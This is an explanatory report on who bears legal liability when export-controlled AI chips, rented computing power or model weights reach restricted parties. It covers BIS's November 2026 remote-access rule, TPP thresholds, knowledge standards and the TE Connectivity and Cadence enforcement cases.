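# Who is liable when restricted AI chips, computing power or models reach someone not permitted to have them

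## What is restricted, and who stands between the maker and the user?

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to supply certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, mainly to keep those chips from China. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The newest is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026 (the "November 2026 rule"). In it, BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that a hostile state with enough of this computing power could develop better weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

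Few chips go straight from maker to user. A foundry manufactures the chip to a designer's plans, another company builds it into a server, a distributor may resell the server, and a data center operator installs it. Customers then rent its computing power over the internet, sometimes through a reseller. When a company uses chips that the United States wants to keep from it, regulators and prosecutors must decide which of these parties is liable.

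### Chips, countries and headquarters

The EAR classify advanced AI chips under number 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and other equipment containing them under related numbers ending in ".z". A summary on the legal site Mondaq lists computers, electronic assemblies and components among the controlled products. A chip therefore remains controlled when it is built into a server.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). According to the National Law Review (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. These operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, make up most of an AI model's arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centers, has a TPP of 15,832, because it can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations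 a second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. BIS uses "aggregate" TPP, the sum over a group of chips, to judge how much computing power a data center gives a customer. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Passing it takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, by the National Law Review's count.

The countries that matter most are those in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* ties the group to the State Department's embargo list, which prevails if the two differ, so membership changes with foreign policy. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from the group in February, after the State Department had dropped it from the embargo list. The AI chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country, and Hong Kong counts as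 part of China.

Since November 2023, the license requirement has depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as its location. A supplier needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by ordering through an office in Singapore. Companies were still asking in 2026 whether this headquarters test applied to the most powerful chips, because BIS had moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. On May 31, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test predated the scheme and still applied. The November 2026 rule has since formally repealed the scheme.

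The same rule added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion means that goods supplied lawfully, or apparently so, move on to a forbidden recipient or use. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips in these countries without a license if the supplier reports the shipments.

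A license is BIS's permission for a particular supply. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), whether a supplier needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. A chip that can go to Japan without a license can still need one for a particular customer there. BIS can refuse an application or attach conditions. For some older chips bound for China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. One condition, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), is that the final recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

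### One sale, and the three acts that need a license

In a hypothetical sale, a US server maker ships 100 servers, each holding eight H100s, to an operator with a data center in Japan. The 800 GPUs have a TPP of 15,832 each, or 12,665,600 in total. A cloud reseller takes all the capacity and rents it to the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. Nobody in the chain holds a license. In a variant of the case, the operator and its data center are in Malaysia, and the operator has no US parent.

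The quantity is close to the threshold of the November 2026 rule. With 94 servers, the subsidiary would have 11,905,664 TPP at its disposal and fall below the threshold, but the 95th server would put it over.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines the acts that can require a license. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so sending the servers to Japan is one. Sending goods to China through Singapore is an export to China, because the stopover doesn't count. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Japanese operator moves ten servers to a sister site in Thailand.

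A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if nothing moves. The operator makes a transfer when it sells its racks to a neighboring company or puts them to a different use. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator needs a license for the change if it starts to give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country more than the threshold amount of computing power, even if the original purchase was lawful.

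US law still applies to the servers in Japan because items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Many goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment are also subject to the EAR, under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen of these rules. Without them, a chip manufactured in Taiwan and shipped directly to a third country could fall outside US control altogether.

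Under these definitions, the text of the November 2026 rule does not cover computing power rented from a US facility, as the National Law Review points out. Chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported, because they never left the United States, and a transfer (in-country) can take place only in a foreign country. The Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent 800 of the same GPUs in the United States without triggering the control that it triggers in Japan.

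Shipping to Japan does not require a license on the basis of destination, so the server maker's legal position depends on who the operator's customers are and what the server maker knew about them. Shipping to Malaysia requires a license because of the destination alone. The server maker is strictly liable if it ships there without one, meaning that it commits a violation whatever it knew.

### What each link can see and stop

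The chip designer, in this case Nvidia, is at the top of the supply chain. It sells much of its output to server makers and distributors, and it knows who its buyers are and what they choose to report about their own orders. It can refuse a sale or hold back the next delivery, but it has little power over chips already delivered.

The foundry and the companies that package and test the finished chips seldom learn where a chip ends up, but they know whose design they are making. The danger for them is that the designer is working for a restricted party. BIS tried to tell them how to check in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Unless BIS's rules recognize the designer as approved or authorized, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues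 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A foundry can keep a chip from being made by declining the work, which no one later in the supply chain can do.

The server maker sees the buyer, delivery address, payment and order size, and can ask whether the site has the power and cooling to run the machines. BIS treats a data center that cannot confirm this, or a customer that will not disclose its headquarters, as a red flag, meaning a sign of possible diversion that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. BIS guidance from May 2025 also asks for closer scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-GPU H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 100 servers in the example need about one megawatt. That is far too little to attract attention, even though the order is large enough for the November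 2026 threshold. The server maker can stop the sale before shipment. Afterwards, its leverage comes from the contract, the warranty and the supply of spare parts, and it may never learn of the reseller.

When a distributor buys servers and resells them, the server maker loses sight of the final buyer. Freight forwarders, who only move goods, can make that buyer even harder to trace. According to Morrison Foerster, US prosecutors allege that the owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, sent chips through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and named forwarders on the paperwork as the final recipients. A distributor can decline an order or keep the goods in its warehouse, and a forwarder can hold a shipment whose paperwork makes no sense.

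The data center operator houses the machines, so it can record which accounts used them, when, and from which internet addresses. Morrison Foerster advises operators to keep these records. The operator can also cut off a customer's access within minutes at any time. In the example, though, the operator's customer is the reseller, and connection logs don't show whether an account registered in Singapore belongs to a company with a parent in China.

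The reseller signs the contract with the subsidiary and takes its money, so it is the first party able to ask who owns the subsidiary. It can close the account, but it owns no hardware and can control the machines only as far as its agreement with the operator allows. BIS counts it as a red flag when a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. To check this, a server maker would have to ask the operator, who would have to ask the reseller. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule covers indirect access through an intermediary of this kind.

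The tenant already knows who its parent company is and what it runs on the GPUs, and it can stop by ending the rental. The end user may be someone else, such as engineers at the parent company who log in from China with the tenant's credentials. The tenant may be the only party that knows about them, and it has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

### Owning a chip, renting its power, copying a model

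Only one party can hold a chip at a time, so an operator that sells a server no longer has it. An investigator can in principle find the server, read its serial number and seize it. Most of the EAR's vocabulary, such as "shipment" and "destination", suits physical goods like these.

Computing power cannot be returned once someone has used it. The 800 GPUs yield 576,000 GPU-hours over a 30-day month, and the operator can withhold only the hours not yet used. Using chips in someone else's data center is called remote access, and for years BIS advised that the EAR did not cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit anything to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent the use of chips abroad that they could not buy. The National Law Review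 connects this with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ranks of importers of advanced AI chips, though it adds that some of the chips were probably diverted to China. The November 2026 rule is aimed at this rental trade.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a file, and whoever holds a copy can run it and make more copies. A supplier can hand over the weights and still have them, and sending the file back achieves nothing unless the recipient also deletes every copy. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions. As with renting out computing power, the developer can then end access at any time, but the customer keeps the answers it already has. The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification for the weights of certain advanced models, 4E091, which BIS never enforced. Holland & Knight's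 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed it.

Renting out computing power can also end up supplying a model. If the Singapore subsidiary trains a model on the rented GPUs and downloads the weights, the parent in China will still have the model even if the operator then cuts off the subsidiary's access.

### What a violation can lead to

BIS can impose a civil fine. The Justice Department can prosecute if it has evidence that the violation was deliberate, and individuals can go to prison. The two often investigate side by side. BIS can also take away a party's export privileges or put a foreign company on the Entity List, after which suppliers generally need a license to send that company anything subject to the EAR. These restrictions may do more harm than a fine to an operator that needs US chips for its next data center.

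## When does liability depend on what a party knew?

BIS can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. Some civil violations do not even require the company to know the facts of the sale, such as who will use the servers, but some license requirements apply only to a supplier that knows them. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant knew the facts, or deliberately avoided learning them, and also knew that the conduct was unlawful.

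### Violations that need no knowledge

The broadest offense in the EAR is section 764.2(a), which forbids any transaction "prohibited by or contrary to" the export control statute, the regulations, or a license or order issued under them. It does not mention knowledge or intent. BIS has to prove that the item needed a license for the place or person it went to, and that no license covered the shipment. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted strict liability for civil export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

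Strict liability applies when the license requirement depends only on the item and its destination, as with an advanced AI chip shipped to China or, since November 2026, to Malaysia. It also applies to sales to companies on the Entity List, whose names any supplier can look up.

Ignorance of the law does not protect the supplier either. Integra, a US transistor maker, knew that it was shipping to customers in Russia. According to BIS, Integra did not notice that these items had needed a license since February 2023, because nobody at the company regularly checked for changes to the EAR. Integra discovered the mistake that October, stopped the shipments and reported itself. BIS brought a case anyway, and Integra settled.

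A civil case begins with a charging letter. If the company does not answer within 30 days, an administrative law judge can find the charges true without a hearing. Companies usually settle.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (50 U.S.C. 4819). The Commerce Department adjusts the flat amount for inflation and raised it to $374,474 in January 2025.

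For AI servers, the value of the transaction matters far more than the flat amount. If the 100 servers in the hypothetical sale to Japan or Malaysia cost $300,000 each, the order is worth $30 million and the maximum penalty is $60 million. Splitting the order into ten shipments would not lower that total, since the server maker would then face ten penalties of up to $6 million each.

### Controls that apply only to a supplier who knows

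Other license requirements depend on what the recipient will do with an item, which a supplier cannot look up. BIS applies most of these end-use controls only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* to TE Connectivity, a maker of electrical connectors and sensors, gives a simple example. Suppliers can send ordinary wire to most customers in China without a license. But under section 744.3, a supplier needs a license if it knows, at the time of export, that the wire is for drones or rockets whose range it cannot determine. BIS charged TE over five shipments of wire, worth $34,508.60 in all, that its salespeople knew or had reason to know were for drones. TE could have lawfully sent the same wire to the same customers if it had had no sign of that use.

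The November 2026 rule's control on data centers works the same way. It requires a license if the supplier knows the chips will go to a data center that gives restricted companies more than the threshold amount of computing power. Knowledge also matters under section 744.23, which covers chips sent outside the restricted countries "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now reads "for" broadly. In BIS's view, the section has always covered a data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power.

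A supplier that learns of the forbidden use only after shipping has not violated an end-use control by shipping the goods. It may still violate General Prohibition 10 if it keeps servicing them.

### What "knowledge" means, phrase by phrase

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* gives "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" the same definition in the EAR. This is unusual because lawyers generally use "reason to know" for what a reasonable person would have concluded, so a careless person can have reason to know something without ever suspecting it.

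The definition begins with "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur". The server maker has positive knowledge if the operator in Japan writes that it has signed a contract to rent the machines to a Chinese company. The chips need not be in use yet, because the definition also covers circumstances that are substantially certain to occur.

Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. BIS gives no percentage for "high". The supplier does not have to be certain or to have been told outright, but a general sense that some chips sold in Southeast Asia end up in China would not meet this test for a particular buyer.

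The rest of the definition lets BIS prove awareness without an admission. BIS can infer awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person", which means that employees saw the warning signs and the supplier went ahead anyway. It can also infer awareness from "willful avoidance of facts", which means that the supplier deliberately avoided learning of the warning signs.

In 2004 BIS proposed a broader definition of "knowledge" that would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". BIS never adopted it, and the current definition still uses "high probability". Under that definition, a supplier lacks knowledge if it should have been suspicious but honestly was not.

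The EAR's definition of knowledge is still stricter than the one in the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes published in 1962. The code also counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The EAR have no such exception, so a salesperson who thinks an order looks bad but decides to trust the customer may be within the definition.

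It is less clear when a company, rather than one of its employees, knows something. Export Law Blog, in a post about BIS's case against Amplifier Research, complained that neither the definition nor section 764.2 settles this. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), enforcers can combine the facts that different employees know and attribute the total to the company, but they cannot do the same with intent. If a technician knows where the servers are and an accountant knows who paid for them, the company may count as knowing that it has supplied a restricted party, even if neither employee knows this.

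### Red flags, self-blinding and letters from BIS

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR, a supplier may generally rely on what its customer tells it. It has no duty to investigate unless a red flag appears or the EAR expressly require a check. Typical red flags are a customer that knows little about the product, one that turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

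Once there is a red flag, the supplier has to ask questions and weigh the answers. If the answers do not resolve the red flag, the supplier should hold the shipment or apply to BIS for a license. A supplier that ships anyway gives BIS evidence of conscious disregard.

The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. A sales manager who tells staff to stop asking who rents the servers is self-blinding, and so is a company that tells staff to keep customers' remarks about end use out of its files. BIS treats a policy of avoiding bad news as willful avoidance of facts, and usually as a reason for a higher penalty.

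In May 2025, BIS added 11 red flags for AI chips. They include an unknown installation address and missing information about headquarters, power supply and cloud users, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025). In a policy statement issued the same day, BIS warned that suppliers may need a license if they know that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese customers, because such models could serve weapons programs or military intelligence. It added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such activity even if the company had not violated the EAR, so a listing does not require proof of knowledge.

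BIS can also require a license regardless of what a supplier knows or believes about its customer, by sending it what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The letter notifies the company that a particular item, customer or use needs a license. In April 2025, for example, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that sending its H20 chip to China required a license. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under the limits then in force. The National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule gives BIS the same power over data centers, allowing it to tell a supplier that certain items present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted use.

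### When the supplier has to prove its case

BIS ordinarily has to show that a chip is controlled, but since the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, a foundry has had to show that an advanced logic chip is not. The rule covers chips made at the 16/14 nanometer node or below, and chips with non-planar transistors, whose channel is not flat. BIS wrote it a few months after the analysis firm TechInsights found a component made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. The order had reportedly come through another chip designer.

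The foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. The designer could be one that BIS's rules recognize as approved or authorized. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packaging company could make that attestation. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a chip below the limit is unlikely to be a leading data center chip.

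The November 2026 rule removed the two attestation-based routes for many foreign designers. According to the National Law Review, the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries newly subject to license requirements. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. According to Holland & Knight, designers headquartered in Israel and some other places cannot qualify as authorized, so they must obtain approval. BIS had earlier extended the deadline for applications to December 31, 2026.

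This presumption is formally about what the chip is, but it has a similar effect to a presumption of knowledge. If the foundry can't rebut it, the chip counts as a restricted data center chip, and the foundry is strictly liable for sending it without a license where one is required, even if the designer called it a phone chip. The November 2026 rule also contains a presumption about knowledge itself, which applies when a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its checks on customers.

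### The "high probability" settlements

Lawyers often cite two settlements as proof that BIS now punishes companies without showing that they had actual knowledge. BIS settled with TE Connectivity on August 15, 2024, and with Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, on July 28, 2025.

BIS charged TE with 79 violations between 2015 and 2019. In 54 of them, it alleged that TE acted with "knowledge or reason to know, including awareness of a high probability". Forty-nine of the 54 were shipments to three listed Chinese organizations, and the other five were shipments of the drone wire. In 2012, a sales director in China had told staff to refer to military customers by numbers so that compliance staff in the United States would not recognize them. Distributors gave other companies' names on the end-use certificates, the forms that state who will use the goods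 and for what. In some deals, a distributor had named the real customer to TE's salespeople in an informal price inquiry.

The goods in all 79 violations were worth about $1.74 million in total, and TE paid $5.8 million. According to BIS's letter, the flat maximum at the time was $364,992 per violation, or about $28.8 million for all 79. BIS said it had reduced the penalty significantly because TE had reported itself and cooperated.

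According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 unlicensed deals worth $45.3 million with a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) between September 2015 and September 2020. It sold or lent CSCC equipment, software and chip designs. CSCC was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 for using US parts in supercomputers believed to serve nuclear weapons work.

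Employees across Cadence had seen warning signs about CSCC. Its address in the customer database, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but there was a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. In May 2015 an employee emailed colleagues to be careful about whether they used CSCC's name or the university's, because the subject was "too sensitive". Sales staff prepared training invitations that identified CSCC's people as belonging to the university. Engineers supervised an installation on the campus, and one technician described the site as "military based". In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding nothing about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

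In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for written assurance that no forbidden user was involved. NYU notes that this did not protect Cadence, which had one export control officer at the time, from liability. Cadence's American lawyers found CSCC's connection to a forbidden user in September 2020 and stopped sales. But Cadence then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a chip company that shared staff with CSCC, and BIS charged the transfer as a violation of General Prohibition 10.

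BIS based 58 of its 61 charges against Cadence on "reason to know". It did not allege any knowledge in the other three, which arose because gaps in Cadence's systems had let Huawei and two other listed companies download its software after Cadence cut them off. BIS set a civil penalty of $95,312,000 and suspended half of it, to be credited once Cadence paid its criminal penalty. Cadence paid more than $140 million in total and had to carry out two audits of its export controls.

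Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* presents the Cadence case as one in which awareness of a high probability creates liability without proof of actual knowledge. That fairly describes what BIS charged, but the evidence in both the Cadence and TE cases was stronger than "awareness of a high probability" suggests. TE's salespeople used code numbers for customers they were hiding. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, quotes court papers in which the government said Cadence's exports went ahead "despite having knowledge" of the alias. Kharon also reports that one employee drafted a presentation explaining that US restrictions barred business with the university.

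BIS did not need to allege knowledge for most of these charges, either. Selling to a listed party without a license is a strict liability violation, even if that party uses an alias. Of the 112 charges in the two cases that mention a high probability, only seven fall under rules that require knowledge: TE's five shipments of drone wire, and Cadence's actual and attempted transfers to Phytium. Alleging knowledge made the other 105 more serious, because BIS's penalty guidelines count awareness as an aggravating factor.

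The phrase "reason to know" will be properly tested in cases about end use, including rented computing power, where there is no violation without knowledge. At one point in the Cadence order, BIS described "reason to know" as awareness of circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence". This is close to the reasonable-person standard that BIS proposed in 2004 and did not adopt. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the definition of knowledge is that broad.

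### When a violation becomes a crime

The Export Control Reform Act makes it a crime to "willfully" commit, attempt or conspire to commit a violation of the controls, or to aid and abet one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

Willfulness means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that the defendant need not have known which law he was breaking. Courts have taken a similar approach in export cases. A server maker's manager who disguises a shipment because "the Americans don't allow this" can be guilty without knowing about export classification 3A090.

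Integra's managers, by contrast, knew where their transistors were going but thought the shipments were lawful, a mistake that leads to a fine, not prison. The same distinction matters for companies that relied on a narrower reading of section 744.23. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that violated its broader reading to disclose the violations themselves. Such a company may owe a civil penalty, but a prosecutor would struggle to show willfulness because BIS had advised for years that remote access fell outside the EAR.

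Cadence pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy. Some of its employees hid the real customer from colleagues, according to Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*. This did not protect the company, because a US corporation is generally criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

A defendant who deliberately avoided the facts can also be convicted, under the doctrine of willful blindness. The Supreme Court set two requirements for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court expressly distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence.

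The EAR's definition of knowledge is wider than willful blindness, because conscious disregard of known facts is enough, without a deliberate act of avoidance. If an account manager receives an email suggesting that the tenant in Japan is Chinese-owned and ships the servers anyway, BIS could infer knowledge. For willful blindness, a prosecutor would look for something more, such as an instruction to the operator to stop sending customer information. Even then, willful blindness only takes the place of knowing the facts, and the prosecutor must still prove willfulness.

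### Does an unknown owner excuse the seller?

Traditionally, the Entity List covered only the companies named on it, so a separate, unlisted subsidiary could buy US goods even if its parent was listed. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 percent rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. Their stakes are added together, so two listed shareholders with 30 and 20 percent are enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not trigger the rule.

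BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

If the Affiliates Rule takes effect again, a seller will not be able to rely on ignorance of who owns its customer. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes the rule as one of strict liability, under which lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defense. Under what BIS calls "Red Flag 29", a seller that knows its customer has a listed shareholder, but not the size of the stake, has to find out or apply for a license. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), that this duty applies even during the suspension.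 That is doubtful, because the suspension also covers the rule's changes to part 732 of the EAR, which contains the red flags. Even so, a listed shareholder is a reason to ask whether the goods will end up with that shareholder.

The suspension of the 50 percent rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even if the parent is not listed. The rule would add companies that have no single Chinese parent. For example, it would cover an operator in Singapore owned 30 percent by one listed shareholder, 20 percent by another and the rest by a local owner, but that operator might well fall outside the headquarters test.

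### The same 100 servers in Japan and Malaysia

In the Malaysian variant of the hypothetical sale, the server maker is strictly liable for shipping without a license, and would be liable even if every tenant were Malaysian. What it knew can still affect the penalty, and determines whether prosecutors can bring a criminal case.

In the Japanese version, the result depends on what the server maker's employees saw and asked before the shipment.

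| What the server maker knew when it shipped without a license | Japan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| It checked the operator's customer records and found nothing suspicious | No violation of the end-use controls | Civil violation |
| The operator would not provide enough information about its customers | Civil violation if the restricted use is real, because BIS presumes knowledge | Civil violation |
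| An employee had seen that the tenant belonged to a Chinese group | Civil violation | Civil violation, probably with a higher penalty |
| Managers knew that the sale was unlawful and went ahead | Crime | Crime |

On BIS's reading of "for", the server maker in Japan would need a license under section 744.23 if it knew about the subsidiary, because the subsidiary would be the only remote user of the machines. It would need one even though the subsidiary, with 94 servers, would stay under the November 2026 threshold.

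### The supplier that was deceived

Under strict liability, BIS can penalize a company even if it was deceived. Another 25 of TE's violations concerned sensors that a Hong Kong distributor bought for two listed Chinese institutions, one of them an aerodynamics research center that tests designs in wind tunnels. The distributor falsified end-use certificates, referred to the center as "Mianyang" for years, and arranged for TE's account manager to meet the center's staff in nearby hotels, never on its premises. BIS accepted that the distributor had deliberately deceived TE, but still charged TE, without alleging knowledge. These sales came to about $1.03 million, more than half the value of all the goods in the case.

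TE was still partly to blame. The center's name appeared in reports that distributors sent to TE's sales staff. The other institution, a university, appeared on the orders under a name only slightly different from its names on the Entity List, and TE's screening missed it. TE checked each transaction separately, against certificates the distributor had written.

The practical case for strict liability is that a false certificate is easy to produce. If it protected the seller, sellers would have reason to collect certificates and ask no further questions. BIS officials talk about these cases in terms of care. After BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch $36.2 million, Assistant Secretary David Peters said it could have avoided the violations with "increased vigilance".

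But the definition of knowledge already covers a seller that ignores reports it has. Strict liability is most useful to BIS when the agency cannot prove what employees noticed, and those cases include companies that did everything right. The server maker in the Malaysian example could be one of them. If the operator forged documents to show a US parent, the server maker would think the exception for US companies applied, but the shipment would still be a violation because the exception depends on where the parent really is.

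A sale to an operator in Japan carries the same risk if the operator is a front that sends the servers on to China. Passing through Japan doesn't change the export's destination, so the server maker would have exported to China without a license. BIS charged TE on similar reasoning for sales through a distributor.

The penalties do vary. GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, sent 74 shipments of wafers worth $17.1 million to a listed company and paid $500,000, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. That is about 3 percent of the value of the goods, whereas Cadence's civil penalty was more than twice the value of its sales to CSCC. Self-reporting and other factors also affect these sums, so the gap does not reflect knowledge alone. BIS has discretion over the penalty and can close a case with a warning letter, but the statutory maximum civil penalty is the same whether the seller knew or was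 deceived.

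## How does the November 2026 rule divide duties between chip seller, data center and tenant?

In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about the EAR, that the EAR do not cover computing power provided over a network. It repeated that view in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A company could keep a program on a US server and let foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

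Both opinions predate the controls on AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added the headquarters test to those controls in October 2023, requiring a license for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say whether this included chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rented.

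The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. Because it is an interim final rule, companies must already follow it while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027.

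Under the rule's main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license if it knows that chips are destined for a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. The headquarters test determines which companies are restricted. The control covers servers and related equipment as well as chips, but not high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips. It applies equally to data centers in Japan, Germany and riskier places. Suppliers cannot use license exceptions, the standing permissions in the EAR to ship without applying, and BIS decides applications case by case.

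### What counts toward 12 million TPP

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a tenant can use at once and, on the face of the rule, not on how long it uses them. A restricted company that rents 750 H100s for three years has 11,874,000 TPP and stays under the threshold, although it gets about 19.7 million GPU-hours. If it rents 800 for one weekend, it exceeds the threshold with only 38,400 GPU-hours.

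WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive without a license, an amount the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold with each new generation. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs are enough to pass it, as are four racks of the GB300 system, which holds 72 GPUs per rack. Three racks fall short, at about 11.7 million TPP.

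BIS also counts a tenant's computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks, even if connected only digitally, let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If a restricted tenant rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total is 12,665,600 TPP, which passes the threshold. If the sites are not linked, each is counted separately at 6,332,800 TPP, and neither passes. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest.

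The rule is less clear when two unrelated restricted companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that BIS has not clearly resolved whether the operator must add the two companies' computing power together. WilmerHale's summary implies that it must. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which supports either reading. Until BIS settles the point, adding the tenants' computing power together is safer.

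### The chip seller

Apart from the license, most of section 744.24's requirements for sellers are meant to make it hard for them not to know whom the data center serves.

A seller of AI chips must now ask a foreign data center how it checks its customers, even if the seller sees no red flag, and must be able to show BIS the answers. These checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to the National Law Review, BIS added this requirement so that companies could not escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

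The seller therefore has to ask about more than the license requirement covers. A cloud startup headquartered in Singapore with no parent company would seem to fall outside the headquarters test, even if an investor in Beijing controls it, but the data center's checks should turn up that investor. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching the term "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the license requirement as covering companies that people in those countries own or control. On that reading, the seller would need a license for chips that serve the startup above the threshold.

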